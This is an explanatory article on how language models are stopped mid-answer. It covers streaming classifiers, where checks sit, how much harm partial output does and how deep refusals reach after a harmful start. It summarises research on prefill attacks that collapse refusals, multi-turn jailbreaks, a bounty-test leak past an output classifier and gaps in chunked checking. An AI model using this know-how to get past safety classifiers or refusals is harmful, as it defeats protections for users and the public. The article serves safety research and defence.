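# Stopping a language model partway through an answer: partial outputs, streaming moderation and how deep refusal reaches

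## How an answer is written token by token, and when it can no longer be taken back

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most chat services send tokens to the user's screen while the model is still writing, which engineers call streaming. If an answer turns harmful halfway through, the model may decline to continue, or a separate program that checks the text may cut it off. By then, the user may already have received part of the answer, and the service may be unable to take it back.

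### One token at a time

To produce the next token, the model takes the user's prompt together with everything it has written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step draws one token from that distribution, mostly one of the likelier ones. The token joins the text, and the model repeats the computation on the text that now includes it. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, a paper about cutting off harmful answers early, write the prompt as P and the answer as t₁ to tₙ, where each token depends on P and on all the tokens before it. Multiplying the steps gives the probability of a whole answer:

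p(t₁, …, tₙ | P) = p(t₁ | P) × p(t₂ | P, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | P, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

An early choice therefore affects everything after it. Ordinary generation also cannot delete earlier tokens, because it only adds to the partial answer, meaning the text up to the current token.

A service does not have to show an answer as it is being written. By default, OpenAI's interface for developers sends the model's output in one piece once it is complete, and developers have to switch streaming on. In the company's guide, a streamed joke about atoms arrives as "Why", "don't", "scientists" and so on, with one fragment per message.

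Streaming lets the user start reading almost at once, although the model doesn't write any faster. Engineers measure the wait as time to first token, which Anthropic's *Reducing latency* defines as the time between sending the prompt and the model's first token of response. NVIDIA, which publishes software for checking model output, timed 20 requests to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. According to its *Working with Streaming Output*, the first text arrived after 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. The slowest request without streaming took 7.4 seconds.

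### Safety training, refusals and classifiers

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model will often comply with a harmful request as it would with any other. Developers then train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it requests paired with good answers and adjust it to make the tokens of those answers more probable. For a harmful request, the good answer is a refusal.

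Preference training instead uses comparisons, in which people or another model mark the better of two answers to the same request. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgements to build a scoring model, then trains the language model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Li and colleagues list RLHF, DPO and training on refusals as the typical techniques, and note that these do not always guarantee safe output.

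All of this training changes token probabilities. A refusal is a string of tokens like any other, so in principle the model can begin one at token 1 or at token 200.

Because safety training leaves gaps, services add classifiers, which are separate models that score how likely a text is to be harmful. Microsoft, for instance, runs both the prompt and the answer through a group of them. The operator sets a threshold, and any text that scores at or above it is treated as harmful. A harmful text that scores below the threshold is a miss, and a harmless text that scores at or above it is a false alarm.

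An operator can usually stop fewer harmless answers only by missing more harmful ones, and vice versa. The classifier that Li and colleagues built checks each token as it arrives and ends the answer once it has flagged a set number of them. As they raised that number, the share of stopped answers that were harmful rose from about 84 to 98 percent, while the share of harmful answers it caught fell from about 99 to 91 percent. They suggest a low number for a children's service and a higher one for customer support, where interrupting harmless answers puts people off.

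Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes a model's refusal from a classifier's stop, though the two can look much the same to a user. When the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. When a classifier intervenes during streaming, the answer breaks off and the service attaches a code to it, confusingly also called "refusal". A request that fails input validation produces an error message and no answer.

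### Four commitment points

A commitment point is the moment after which a given means can no longer take back a piece of text or its effect. The commitment point depends on the means, because the server, the app on the user's phone and the user can each reverse different things.

Suppose a cooking assistant runs on a language model connected to a grocer's ordering program. A user asks for a bread recipe for eight people and wants the assistant to order the flour. The answer will be 400 tokens long, with the recipe first and an order that the grocer's program can execute in the last 40 tokens. The recipe needs 1.2 kilograms of flour. At token 130 the most likely choice is "1", but the model samples "12" instead, and "kilograms" follows. Too much flour is harmless, but the error serves here as an example of a passage that a service would want to stop.

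The slip's earliest commitment point comes when the token enters the text on which the model conditions, and that happens the instant the sampling step draws it. From token 131 onwards the model computes its probabilities from a recipe with 12 kilograms of flour in it, and it may well scale up the water to match. It can write a correction, but the wrong figure stays in the text beside the correction. To get rid of the figure, the software that runs the model has to cut the text back to token 129 and let the model write on from there. (Some researchers have trained models to discard their own text in this way, which they call backtracking.)

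The problem carries over from one turn to the next, because the model conditions on its finished answer when it writes the next one. After a classifier stops an answer, Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the stop, or to clear the conversation. Developers who continue without doing so get more refusals.

Next, the server releases the token. Until then, the server can hold it in a buffer while the text is checked, and discarding it wastes only computing time. After release, the server can still withhold later tokens and signal the app to blank out what is on the screen, but the app's developer decides whether the app does so. If a developer's program saves every fragment to disk as it arrives, that program has its own copy of "12 kilograms", which the server cannot delete.

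Then a person reads the text or copies it. Once the user has written the quantity of flour on a shopping list, blanking the screen doesn't help, but a correction fixes nearly all of the problem. A correction would help much less if someone had just read working instructions for something dangerous, because it wouldn't make them forget the instructions.

The last commitment point is the moment a program acts on the text. The grocer's program can execute the order once it is complete, at token 400, but a check can still run first. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes checks that run before a tool (an outside program that a model can operate) and can reject the model's call to it. OpenAI also documents a pause in which a person approves or rejects a sensitive action, such as cancelling a customer's order. Once the program has acted, whether the result can be undone depends on the action. The user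 can probably cancel the flour until the van leaves, but nobody can reliably recall an email.

These events need not come in the order of the example. A program on the server can act on text before the user receives any of it, and even if no person ever reads it. The output checks in OpenAI's software for agents (models that use tools to carry out a task) run on the agent's final output, when the tools may already have acted. Such a check could keep the recipe from the user but come too late to stop the delivery of 12 kilograms of flour.

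### Recognising, stopping, undoing, preventing delivery

People often confuse these four, and the flour order helps to distinguish them. Recognising means the model or a classifier detects a problem in the text. Stopping means no further tokens follow. Undoing means removing the text or reversing its effect. Preventing delivery means the text never reaches the user.

Detecting a problem, stopping the model, withholding its text, undoing an action and correcting the answer can each happen without the others. A developer can ask OpenAI for moderation scores, which rate a text for harm, along with a streamed answer, but the scores arrive only after the full output is available. They may correctly flag the passage at token 130, but by then the model has finished writing. A classifier that halts the answer at token 200 stops the model, but the user can still see the 12 kilograms on the screen.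 A server that lets the model finish and then discards all 400 tokens prevents delivery without stopping the model. If the user cancels the order, that undoes the action, but the recipe is still wrong.

### Where the check sits

A service can check the request before the model writes anything, check the whole answer before releasing it, or check the answer piece by piece as it releases it. The table shows the drawbacks of each option for the bread recipe. Exposure means the harmful tokens that reach the user before a stop takes effect. The pieces are 200 tokens long, and we assume that a check always flags the slip if it is in the text being checked.

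| Check | Added wait before the first words | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| On the request, before writing | One check | All of it, since the request is harmless and passes |
| On the whole answer, before release | 400 tokens of writing and one check | None |
| On each piece, before its release | 200 tokens of writing and one check | None |
| On each piece, after its release | None | Tokens 130 to 200 |

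*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking the request has one clear advantage over checking during streaming, which is that the request is a complete text rather than a fragment. Checking the request also adds only a short delay. Some developers want to avoid even that, and OpenAI's software by default starts this check and the model at the same time, so the model may already have run tools by the time the check triggers.

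Checking only the prompt is unreliable because a prompt is a rough guide to its answer. The dataset that Li and colleagues assembled has 12,677 harmful answers to harmful prompts, 6,091 harmless answers to harmful prompts, and 160 harmful answers to harmless prompts. Those proportions come from how they collected the data, so we can infer little from them about ordinary traffic. Still, on this dataset, even a perfect prompt check would have let through the 160 harmful answers and blocked the 6,091 harmless ones.

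OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* makes checking the whole answer before release the default, recommending it where compliance is critical and reserving streaming for low-risk uses. The user never sees anything the check catches, but has to wait for the whole answer to be written, which takes longer for longer answers. Timings by Kavumba and colleagues imply roughly 10 milliseconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and 100 milliseconds for one with 70 billion. At those speeds, the bread recipe would take about 4 seconds to appear with the smaller model and about 40 with the larger. The classifiers they timed needed only 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, so nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the model to finish.

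Checking during release shortens that wait, but the operator must choose whether to send each piece before or after checking it. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes both options. By default, the AWS service holds each piece until it has been scanned. In the other mode, it sends pieces at once, scans them in the background and blocks only the text that comes after the scan finds a problem. NVIDIA's toolkit instead sends each piece before checking it by default, in pieces of 200 tokens. Its *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* warns that users will already have received any text that the check then blocks. NVIDIA's average of 0.55 seconds to the first token comes from this setting, so it does not show how quickly text would arrive if the check came first.

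Smaller pieces shorten the wait for each check and, where text is released before it is checked, reduce the reader's exposure to unchecked text. They also require more checks, each on less new text. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters. OpenAI warns developers that partial answers may be harder to evaluate than complete ones. This limits what a buffer can do, because it holds back only text that the check flags before release.

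NVIDIA's settings reduce the problem by including the last 50 tokens of each piece in the next check, so that a sentence crossing the boundary is checked whole. For the bread recipe, the second check would cover tokens 151 to 400. If the number of guests came up only at token 250, the first check would let the 12 kilograms of flour pass because it would have nothing to compare the amount with, and the second check would no longer include the flour.

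## How much harm a partial answer can do

Exposure in the bread recipe was a count of tokens, which treats all tokens alike. But seventy tokens of abuse can hurt as much as a page of it, while the first seventy tokens of a long technical procedure may be useless. The benefit of stopping an answer depends on what the user already has when the stop takes effect and what would have come next.

### Harm as a function of the cut

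Suppose an answer would run to n tokens if nobody interfered, and the service cuts it after token c. Write H(c) for the harm that results when the user receives the first c tokens and nothing more. The complete answer does harm H(n), so a stop at c prevents

H(n) − H(c)

If an answer opens with an insult, H jumps almost to its full height within a few tokens and stays there, so stopping at token 20 prevents very little. Not every service would count an insult as harm. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a streaming classifier, which scores a partial answer while the model is still writing it. Under its rules, a rude answer is safe unless it also helps someone do harm.

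When the answer is a procedure with many steps, the harm H grows as the model outputs more of them. If each step is useful by itself, H rises steadily, and stopping halfway prevents about half the harm. If the steps are worthless without the last one, H stays low until near the end, and stopping halfway prevents nearly all the harm.

H can also fall as an answer continues. Suppose someone with a headache asks how to take paracetamol, and the answer is two 500-milligram tablets, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. If the service cuts the answer before the last clause, a user who takes two tablets every four hours will swallow twelve in a day. The complete answer is harmless, so H(n) − H(c) is negative and the stop itself causes the harm. A classifier could well stop the answer there, because words like "overdose" appear in warnings. Lenin and colleagues report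 that classifiers can misfire on single words, such as "crack" in an answer about pastry.

The paracetamol example rests on reasoning, and the closest measurements are of a different kind of omission. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) tested a rule that left out generated text classified as redundant. The researchers read 300 omissions and found that 65.0 percent were harmful, meaning the answer lost something the reader needed. Some omissions removed the answer itself because it looked like a restatement of the question. Under a stricter version of the rule, 37 of 363 omissions (10.2 percent) were still harmful. These rates don't carry over to safety stops, but they are a reason not to assume that removing text is always the cautious choice.

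### The case for stopping partway

Cutting off a harmful answer makes sense if enough of the harm is still to come, the classifier detects it in time, and the text already on the screen is of little use. The third condition can fail when the first holds, because the beginning of an answer may be harmful enough to matter even if the rest would be far worse.

### Where the harm lies

To train a monitor for unfinished answers, Li and colleagues needed to know which parts of an answer are harmful. Their dataset, FineHarm, has about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers with a label on every word. They rejected two other labelling methods after checking the results by hand and finding neither set of labels reasonable. One compared a safety-trained model with an uncensored version of it and marked the tokens to which the two gave very different probabilities. The other had a language model make each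 answer harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and marked the deletions.

In the method Li and colleagues kept, a language model splits each answer into sentences and labels each sentence as harmful or harmless. Software then identifies the parts of speech, and every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence gets a harmful label. All other words count as harmless. They dropped any answer whose sentence labels contradicted the label for the whole answer.

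In harmful answers to harmful prompts, this method labels 46.0 percent of sentences and 32.8 percent of words as harmful. These answers average 416 words, about 136 of them labelled harmful. Across the dataset, the labelled words are spread roughly evenly from the beginning of the answers to the end. If every labelled word did equal harm, H would on average rise in a nearly straight line, and stopping an answer one fifth of the way through would prevent about four fifths of the harm.

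Individual answers can differ greatly from that average. One example in FineHarm, a script inciting hatred of a religious group, is hateful from the start. Another responds to four tasks by sorting some numbers, writing a poem about the ocean, explaining how to break into an email account and suggesting an omelette. Its H is flat through the numbers and the poem, rises during the third task and is flat again for the omelette, when stopping the answer would no longer prevent any harm.

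The word labels are also much cruder than the sentence labels. In the sentence "Wait until your neighbour leaves for work, then break the kitchen window", the rule labels "wait", "neighbour", "work" and "kitchen" as harmful along with "break", although nothing before the comma is objectionable. The 32.8 percent figure therefore depends partly on how many nouns, verbs and adjectives English sentences contain. Li and colleagues concede that the rule may miss nuances. They preferred it because a monitor trained on these labels scored best, but that test measured how well the monitor classified whole answers, which it could do even if many of the word labels were wrong. The sentence labels are also open to question, because the instructions told the labelling model to mark sentences that were "harmful or sensitive".

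Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, compared such monitors with human judgement. They took 300 answers in which the harmful passages were easy to locate and had people mark the harmful tokens. The monitor trained on FineHarm tended to stop before the first marked token, as did Qwen3Guard, a streaming classifier from the Chinese company Alibaba. Fang and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, think these monitors tend to react to keywords. When an answer does turn harmful, stopping early only means the user sees less of it, and Li and colleagues designed their monitor to anticipate harm. But a monitor that reacts to keywords can also stop harmless answers that contain them.

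For their own timing benchmark, Qwen3Guard's developers asked annotators to mark the earliest sentence in which an answer becomes unsafe or controversial. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains that they labeled sentences instead of words because annotators seldom agree about single tokens. After the developers discarded answers with inconsistent marks, 813 remained. Kavumba and colleagues note that in 91 percent of these, the marked sentence is the first one.

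That is compatible with the even spread in FineHarm. The benchmark locates the onset, the first point at which the text is itself harmful, and when nearly half the sentences are harmful, the first usually comes early. If each sentence independently had a 46 percent chance of being harmful, the onset would fall within the first three sentences in 84 percent of answers.

Lenin and colleagues found that harm starts even earlier in their first training set, where 141,599 of 144,721 harmful answers (97.8 percent) are harmful from the first token. They attribute this to compliant models, which tend to start answering immediately. The harmful answers came from models with reduced safety training, so the figure may not hold for a well-trained model that goes wrong halfway. When an answer refuses first and then complies, they count the harm from where the harmful content begins.

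On this evidence, harm usually starts early. There is then little reason to stop an insult partway, because the first sentence may contain all of it. Stopping a procedure is still much more useful, since the first sentence may only introduce the steps. Kavumba and colleagues observe that the marked sentence typically opens with neutral words, so they measure the timing of a stop relative to the end of that sentence.

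### Whether the classifier detects it in time

Qwen3Guard's first flag fell inside the marked sentence in nearly 86 percent of the 813 answers. The developers also tested 569 answers that included the model's reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before replying. The classifier detected harmful content within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8 percent of them.

Kavumba and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter version of their classifier stopped 92.6 percent of the 813 answers by the end of the marked sentence. It stopped 2.5 percent (about 20 answers) later and missed 4.9 percent (about 40), so missing harm was a bigger problem than catching it late. But a stop can count as on time even if the user has already read the entire harmful sentence. Because every answer in the benchmark is harmful, a classifier that flagged everything at the first token would also get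 a perfect score. Kavumba and colleagues therefore measured false alarms on harmless answers that share vocabulary with harmful ones, and found a rate of 4.5 percent.

The share of an answer that gets out before a stop varies widely. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that judges an answer sentence by sentence. On average, it had processed 4.67 percent of the answer when it first flagged harm in one test set and 26.69 percent in another. For a 400-token answer, that would be about 19 or 107 tokens. Lenin and colleagues advise operators who cannot tolerate any leak in the most severe categories to hold back a short buffer.

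### What the delivered text is worth

Counting tokens or sentences doesn't show whether a partial answer would help anyone. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper about Anthropic's classifiers for requests and answers concerning weapons of mass destruction, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a method called rubric grading. They collected answers to a dangerous question from a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. A language model used those answers to write a rubric, a list of the key pieces of information. A grading model then awarded the answer under test points for each item it contained, and the researchers compared its total with the average for the first model's answers. If those average 10 points, an answer with 5 has half the detail.

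Grading the same answer at successive cuts would give only a rough curve for H, because a rubric doesn't measure whether the missing items are the ones the user needed. Sharma and colleagues found that testers could score well by eliciting very long answers, or by rewording a question so innocently that the answer was less useful. The grader also didn't reliably separate general knowledge from instructions someone could act on. Whether a partial answer counts as a success for the attacker also depends on the pass mark. In one set of trials an answer needed half the unguarded score. In another it had to cover only a quarter of the topics, including at least two harmful ones, and pass some further checks. A partial answer with 30 percent of the detail could fail the first test and meet the rubric requirement of the second.

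Sharma and colleagues also examined what users would have seen before a stop. The system blocked 96.70 percent of 10,000 attempts to get round the safeguards. Where the output classifier blocked an answer, they cut it at the token that triggered the classifier and had a language model compare the text before that point with an unguarded answer. The model judged 117 of the partial answers harmful, or 1.17 percent of all attempts. This is the most direct evidence that text delivered before a stop is usually of little use. The percentage would be higher among only the answers cut partway, because the 10,000 attempts include those blocked at the request, before any text appeared.

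A deployment error during the same project shows how much a short delay in stopping an answer can matter. Anthropic offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards on nearly every dangerous question in a field. The testers had ten questions, and an answer passed if it had half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. One report at first looked like a complete defeat of the system. Sharma and colleagues found that the output classifier had flagged harmful content, but the error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

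That is roughly a hundred English words per answer. Together with the text before the flag, it was apparently enough to make a working classifier look broken. The 117 harmful partial answers came from a different version of the system with different questions, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that H can rise steeply just after a classifier fires. NVIDIA's default of releasing 200 tokens before each check can expose more than 128 tokens even without an error.

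### A task with N steps

Even a detailed answer may not be enough to complete a long task. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which someone must complete N steps, all of them necessary, and asks the language model for help with each. They assume that a step succeeds 95 percent of the time with an answer as detailed as an unguarded model's, 50 percent of the time with half the detail, and 5 percent of the time otherwise. From their best tester's results they estimate that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail on 60 percent of steps and half the detail on the other 40 percent. The chance of completing one step is then

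0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

compared with 0.95 without the classifiers. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all N is 0.77 or 0.95 multiplied by itself N times. The last column of the table changes one assumption and allows a second, independent attempt at any step that fails.

| Steps | Success, unguarded | Success, guarded | Reduction | Reduction with a second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
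| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2-fold | 1.05-fold |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold | 13-fold |

For 50 steps, Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold in the chance of success. They simulated the process many times, and a few runs with unusually high chances of success raise the average above the median, so the calculation from averages gives a smaller reduction.

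The 36,000-fold reduction for a 50-step task depends on assuming that steps are independent and that one failure ends the task. Sharma and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration, and they acknowledge that real steps depend on one another and that people can recover from mistakes by asking again. A single extra attempt per step shrinks the reduction to 13-fold, as the last column shows. The model supports the claim that partial answers are less useful for long tasks, but it doesn't establish how much less, and the protection nearly disappears for a task with one step.

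The assumption that all steps are equally hard may err in the other direction. In the bounty trials, only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. If the classifiers block answers about one step of a task that well, a user could get good answers about all the other steps and still be unable to finish.

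## How deep into an answer refusal still works

A model writing a harmful answer could stop by itself before any classifier intervenes. A refusal can in principle begin at any token, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that refusals usually start within the first 20 tokens. Well-trained models seldom write 20 or 100 harmful tokens, so it is hard to observe whether they can still refuse after that point.

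Researchers begin the model's answer with a harmful start, the opening of a harmful answer, and let the model continue. Refusal depth is the number of tokens of such a start that a model can receive and still refuse. A model might refuse 95 percent of requests after a five-token start and 30 percent after a fifty-token one, so giving the depth as a single number requires a cut-off, such as the longest start after which the model still refuses half the requests.

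### Safety in the opening words

The term "shallow safety alignment" comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call safety training shallow if it changes the base model (the model before that training) mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. They studied two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Their test set had 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful.

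The trained models refused in nearly uniform language. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the trained version of Llama-2-7B, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases, and the trained Gemma opened with "I am unable" in 96.7 percent. Qi and colleagues then made the base models begin their answers with refusal phrases like these. The share of instructions that drew harmful answers from the Llama base model fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent.

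A few words of refusal are thus enough to close most of the gap in behaviour between an untrained model and a trained one. Training that changed only the opening of a reply could therefore pass ordinary safety tests, though this doesn't prove that training did change only the opening. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *ShallowDefend* for two newer chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They had the models write down a decision to comply or refuse before each reply. When they forced the decision to be "refuse", every reply was safe, even before they had trained the models to use this format.

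### Comparing the two models token by token

To see where training changed a model, researchers can run the trained model and its base model over the same harmful answer. At position k, both models read the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and each gives a probability to every token that could come next. Write q(v) for the trained model's probability of token v and b(v) for the base model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at that position is

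D(k) = Σ q(v) × ln( q(v) / b(v) )

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D(k) is zero if the two models agree exactly, and it is large if the trained model favours tokens that the base model thought unlikely. One answer gives a noisy curve, so researchers average over many. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, writes out the average, which for N answers is

mean D(k) = (1/N) × [ D₁(k) + D₂(k) + … + D_N(k) ]

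Suppose an answer has two tokens and the models have only two options for each. The harmful answer begins "Yes, first".

| Position | Options | Base model | Trained model | D(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Sorry" / "Yes" | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 2.16 |
| 2, after "Yes" | "but" / "first" | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.08 / 0.92 | 0.008 |

At position 1 the sum is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.90), or about 2.16. At position 2 the models barely differ. Training cuts the probability of "Yes, first" from 0.90 × 0.95 = 86 percent to 0.02 × 0.92 = 2 percent. But if somebody else supplies the "Yes", the trained model continues with "first" 92 percent of the time, against 95 percent for the base model. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, where the first harmful token has probability zero but everything after it would follow with certainty.

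The measurement required harmful answers to all 330 instructions, which came from a version of GPT-3.5 with its safeguards defeated. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, formally define this pattern using two positions, t₁ and t₂. Before t₁ the trained model closely matches the refusals in its training data, and after t₂ it is almost indistinguishable from the base model. They expect the model to continue harmfully when given a harmful start longer than t₂. The point where the divergence fades should therefore roughly predict the refusal depth.

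Real models fit the definition only loosely, because the difference shrinks with depth but doesn't disappear. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counted the tokens that the base model gave a higher probability than the trained model did. In harmful contexts, there were 45 such tokens at the first three positions and still 35 from about the fifteenth position on.

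*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how far training lowers the log-probability of each token in a harmful answer. Standard DPO training lowered it by 3.3 on average at positions 20 to 100. If those are natural logarithms, a typical token became about 27 times less likely. This doesn't necessarily make the model refuse, because it can still give a harmful answer in different words.

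The divergence D(k) also picks up differences unrelated to safety, because a chat model differs from its base model in tone and layout as well as in what it refuses. *Rethinking Deep Alignment* found that many of the affected tokens had nothing to do with harm. One remedy is to draw the same curve for harmless text, as *SAVeR²* does, and look for a gap between the two curves. Calculating D(k) also requires the full output probabilities of both models, which companies seldom release for their commercial systems, whereas counting refusals after a harmful start requires only the text of the answer.

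### Refusals after a harmful start

Qi and colleagues used the harmful answers from GPT-3.5 for this test as well. They started Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the opening tokens of each and had GPT-4 judge what followed. The share of harmful answers rose from near zero with no supplied tokens to 42.1 percent with 5 tokens, 51.5 percent with 10, 56.1 percent with 20 and 57.0 percent with 40.

The first five tokens of a harmful start caused most of the increase in harmful answers, and lengthening the start from 20 to 40 tokens made almost no difference. With a 40-token start, the trained model gave harmful answers nearly as often as the base model did with no start (68.6 percent). This comparison is loose because a harmful start would presumably have made the base model worse too. Xie and colleagues tested 100 instructions from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and also found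 that harmful answers became more common as the start grew longer.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, extended the test to much longer partial answers and more recent models. They needed long harmful answers, which well-trained models rarely write, so they fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with every request. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They cut these answers off at various depths, had each tested model continue from there, and searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases.

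Many open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss from 2025, refused nearly every AdvBench request when the answer had no harmful start, but fewer than 10 percent after a harmful start of 25 tokens. Google's Gemma-2-9B refused between 0 and 1.3 percent of requests across four test sets after a 500-token start. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, also from 2025, kept refusing after longer starts than these models did, but its refusal rate fell below 25 percent at 100 tokens and towards 0 to 15 percent with starts of up to 2,500 tokens.

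Twenty-five tokens is about one sentence, and human annotators judged that most answers in Qwen3Guard's benchmark became harmful in their first sentence. These open models have therefore probably lost most of their ability to refuse by the time they finish a harmful first sentence.

More recent models have the same weakness. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tested several small open models in November 2026, including Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B with its reasoning mode switched off. They used 572 harmful requests in three sets, and a classifier judged whether the newly written text was harmful. The table gives the lowest and highest share of harmful answers across the three sets, before the researchers applied any defence.

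| Model | No start | Short start | 500-token start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2–10% | 54–65% | 88–90% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0–5% | 81–89% | 91–94% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0–1% | 64–79% | 83–92% |

The two newer models give harmful answers less often than Llama-3.1-8B when they write the whole answer themselves, but more often when a short start is written for them. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that a very low rate of harmful answers in ordinary testing is weak evidence of deep refusal.

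All three are small, and these results don't establish how the strongest commercial models of late 2026 would behave. Claude Sonnet 4 did better than the open models at moderate depths, so size or more thorough training may help. *Any-Depth Alignment* and *J-Anchor* both propose ways to restore refusals while the model is writing.

### What counts as a refusal

The keyword search that Zhang and colleagues used misses refusals in unusual words and refusals that begin after its 50-token window. It can also count a phrase such as "I cannot" as a refusal when the phrase is part of a harmful text. The window seems reasonable for ordinary answers, since refusals usually start within 20 tokens, but a model that has to break off in the middle of a list might finish the item first and start its refusal after the window ends.

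An answer that contains no refusal can still be vague, wrong or harmless. This may be why the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat look milder than those of Zhang and colleagues. After 40 tokens, GPT-4 still judged 43 percent of the Llama model's answers not harmful, but some of those may not have contained a refusal. The harmful starts also came from different models, and their style could have affected the results.

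Yang and colleagues avoid most of these problems by judging the content of up to 512 tokens of the continuation. Their figures of 83 to 94 percent after a long start suggest that when small models fail to refuse, they usually produce harmful text. However, their classifier doesn't measure how useful that text would be.

The short start of an answer may also contain very little harm. The model can then stop refusing while the harm curve H is still close to zero, and a classifier could still prevent most of the damage.

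### Text that the model did not write

The models in these experiments were given harmful openings that they hadn't written themselves. The result may not carry over to harmful text that a model writes itself, because there is evidence that models don't always treat the two alike.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether models notice inserted text. They asked harmless questions with two options, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, because a model might turn away from harmful topics for safety reasons. They kept the questions that a model answered consistently across seven rewordings, then inserted text arguing for the option the model had not chosen. In one version, this text was roughly the first 25 words of the answer.

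When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9 and 35 percent of the insertions, depending on where the researchers had placed them, and never denied writing its own text. Recognising an insertion was largely separate from resisting it. When the text was inserted at the start of the answer, the model flagged the insertion but went along with it in 28 percent of cases. In another 12 percent, it returned to its own preference without flagging anything.

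Some refusals after a harmful start may therefore be reactions to text that contradicts what the model would have written. If so, the test overstates how well the model would recover from its own mistakes. The collapse in refusals is harder to explain this way, because detecting inserted text should, if anything, make a model more likely to abandon it.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models had much lower entropy when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's answer to the same question. Entropy, which can be measured without asking the model anything, is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain. If the finding also holds for harmful text, a model would be more certain of its next tokens when continuing a harmful start of its own than an inserted one, and so perhaps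 even less likely to refuse. The effect was close to zero in models with around 2 billion parameters and largest at around 70 billion, so it should matter least for the small open models that supply most of the data on refusal depth.

The harmful-start test also differs from real use in its requests. It gives a model a plainly harmful request that the model would normally refuse, along with the start of an answer that complies. In real use, a model mostly begins a harmful answer because it has misjudged the request, which the user may have disguised. The test doesn't show whether the model would detect that error while writing the answer.

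### What it says about normal use

Developers, unlike people typing into a chatbot, can sometimes write the beginning of a model's answer. Anthropic documents a feature for this, which developers can use, for instance, to constrain the form of a response. The model continues from the text they supply. Models without the feature return an error. These include Claude 4.6 and all later versions, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), the release notes of a company that makes software for AI agents. This restriction blocks one route to misuse, but it also keeps outside researchers from running the test on those models through the ordinary interface. It can't be enforced on an open model, because whoever runs the model controls all of the text.

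A model can also answer a harmful request instead of refusing when nobody has supplied the start of the answer. Qi and colleagues sampled answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat under many different settings and obtained harmful answers to 54.9 percent of their instructions. An unlikely first token is sometimes enough to prevent a refusal, and such a token is more likely to appear at least once when more answers are sampled.

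Long conversations can also get past a model's refusal training. Ma and colleagues tested models on five sets of conversations that approach a harmful request over several turns. On average, Llama-3.1-8B replied safely in 59.9 percent of them and Qwen3-8B in 46.1 percent. Ma and colleagues argue that the earlier turns make it natural for the model to begin its reply by complying, and that shallow training offers no protection after that point. That is plausible, but the scores don't show where in the reply the model went wrong, and the model may instead have failed to recognise the request as harmful.

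The harmful-start test measures a conditional probability, namely how often a model continues once it has begun. The risk to users also depends on how often it begins:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful start) × P(no recovery | harmful start)

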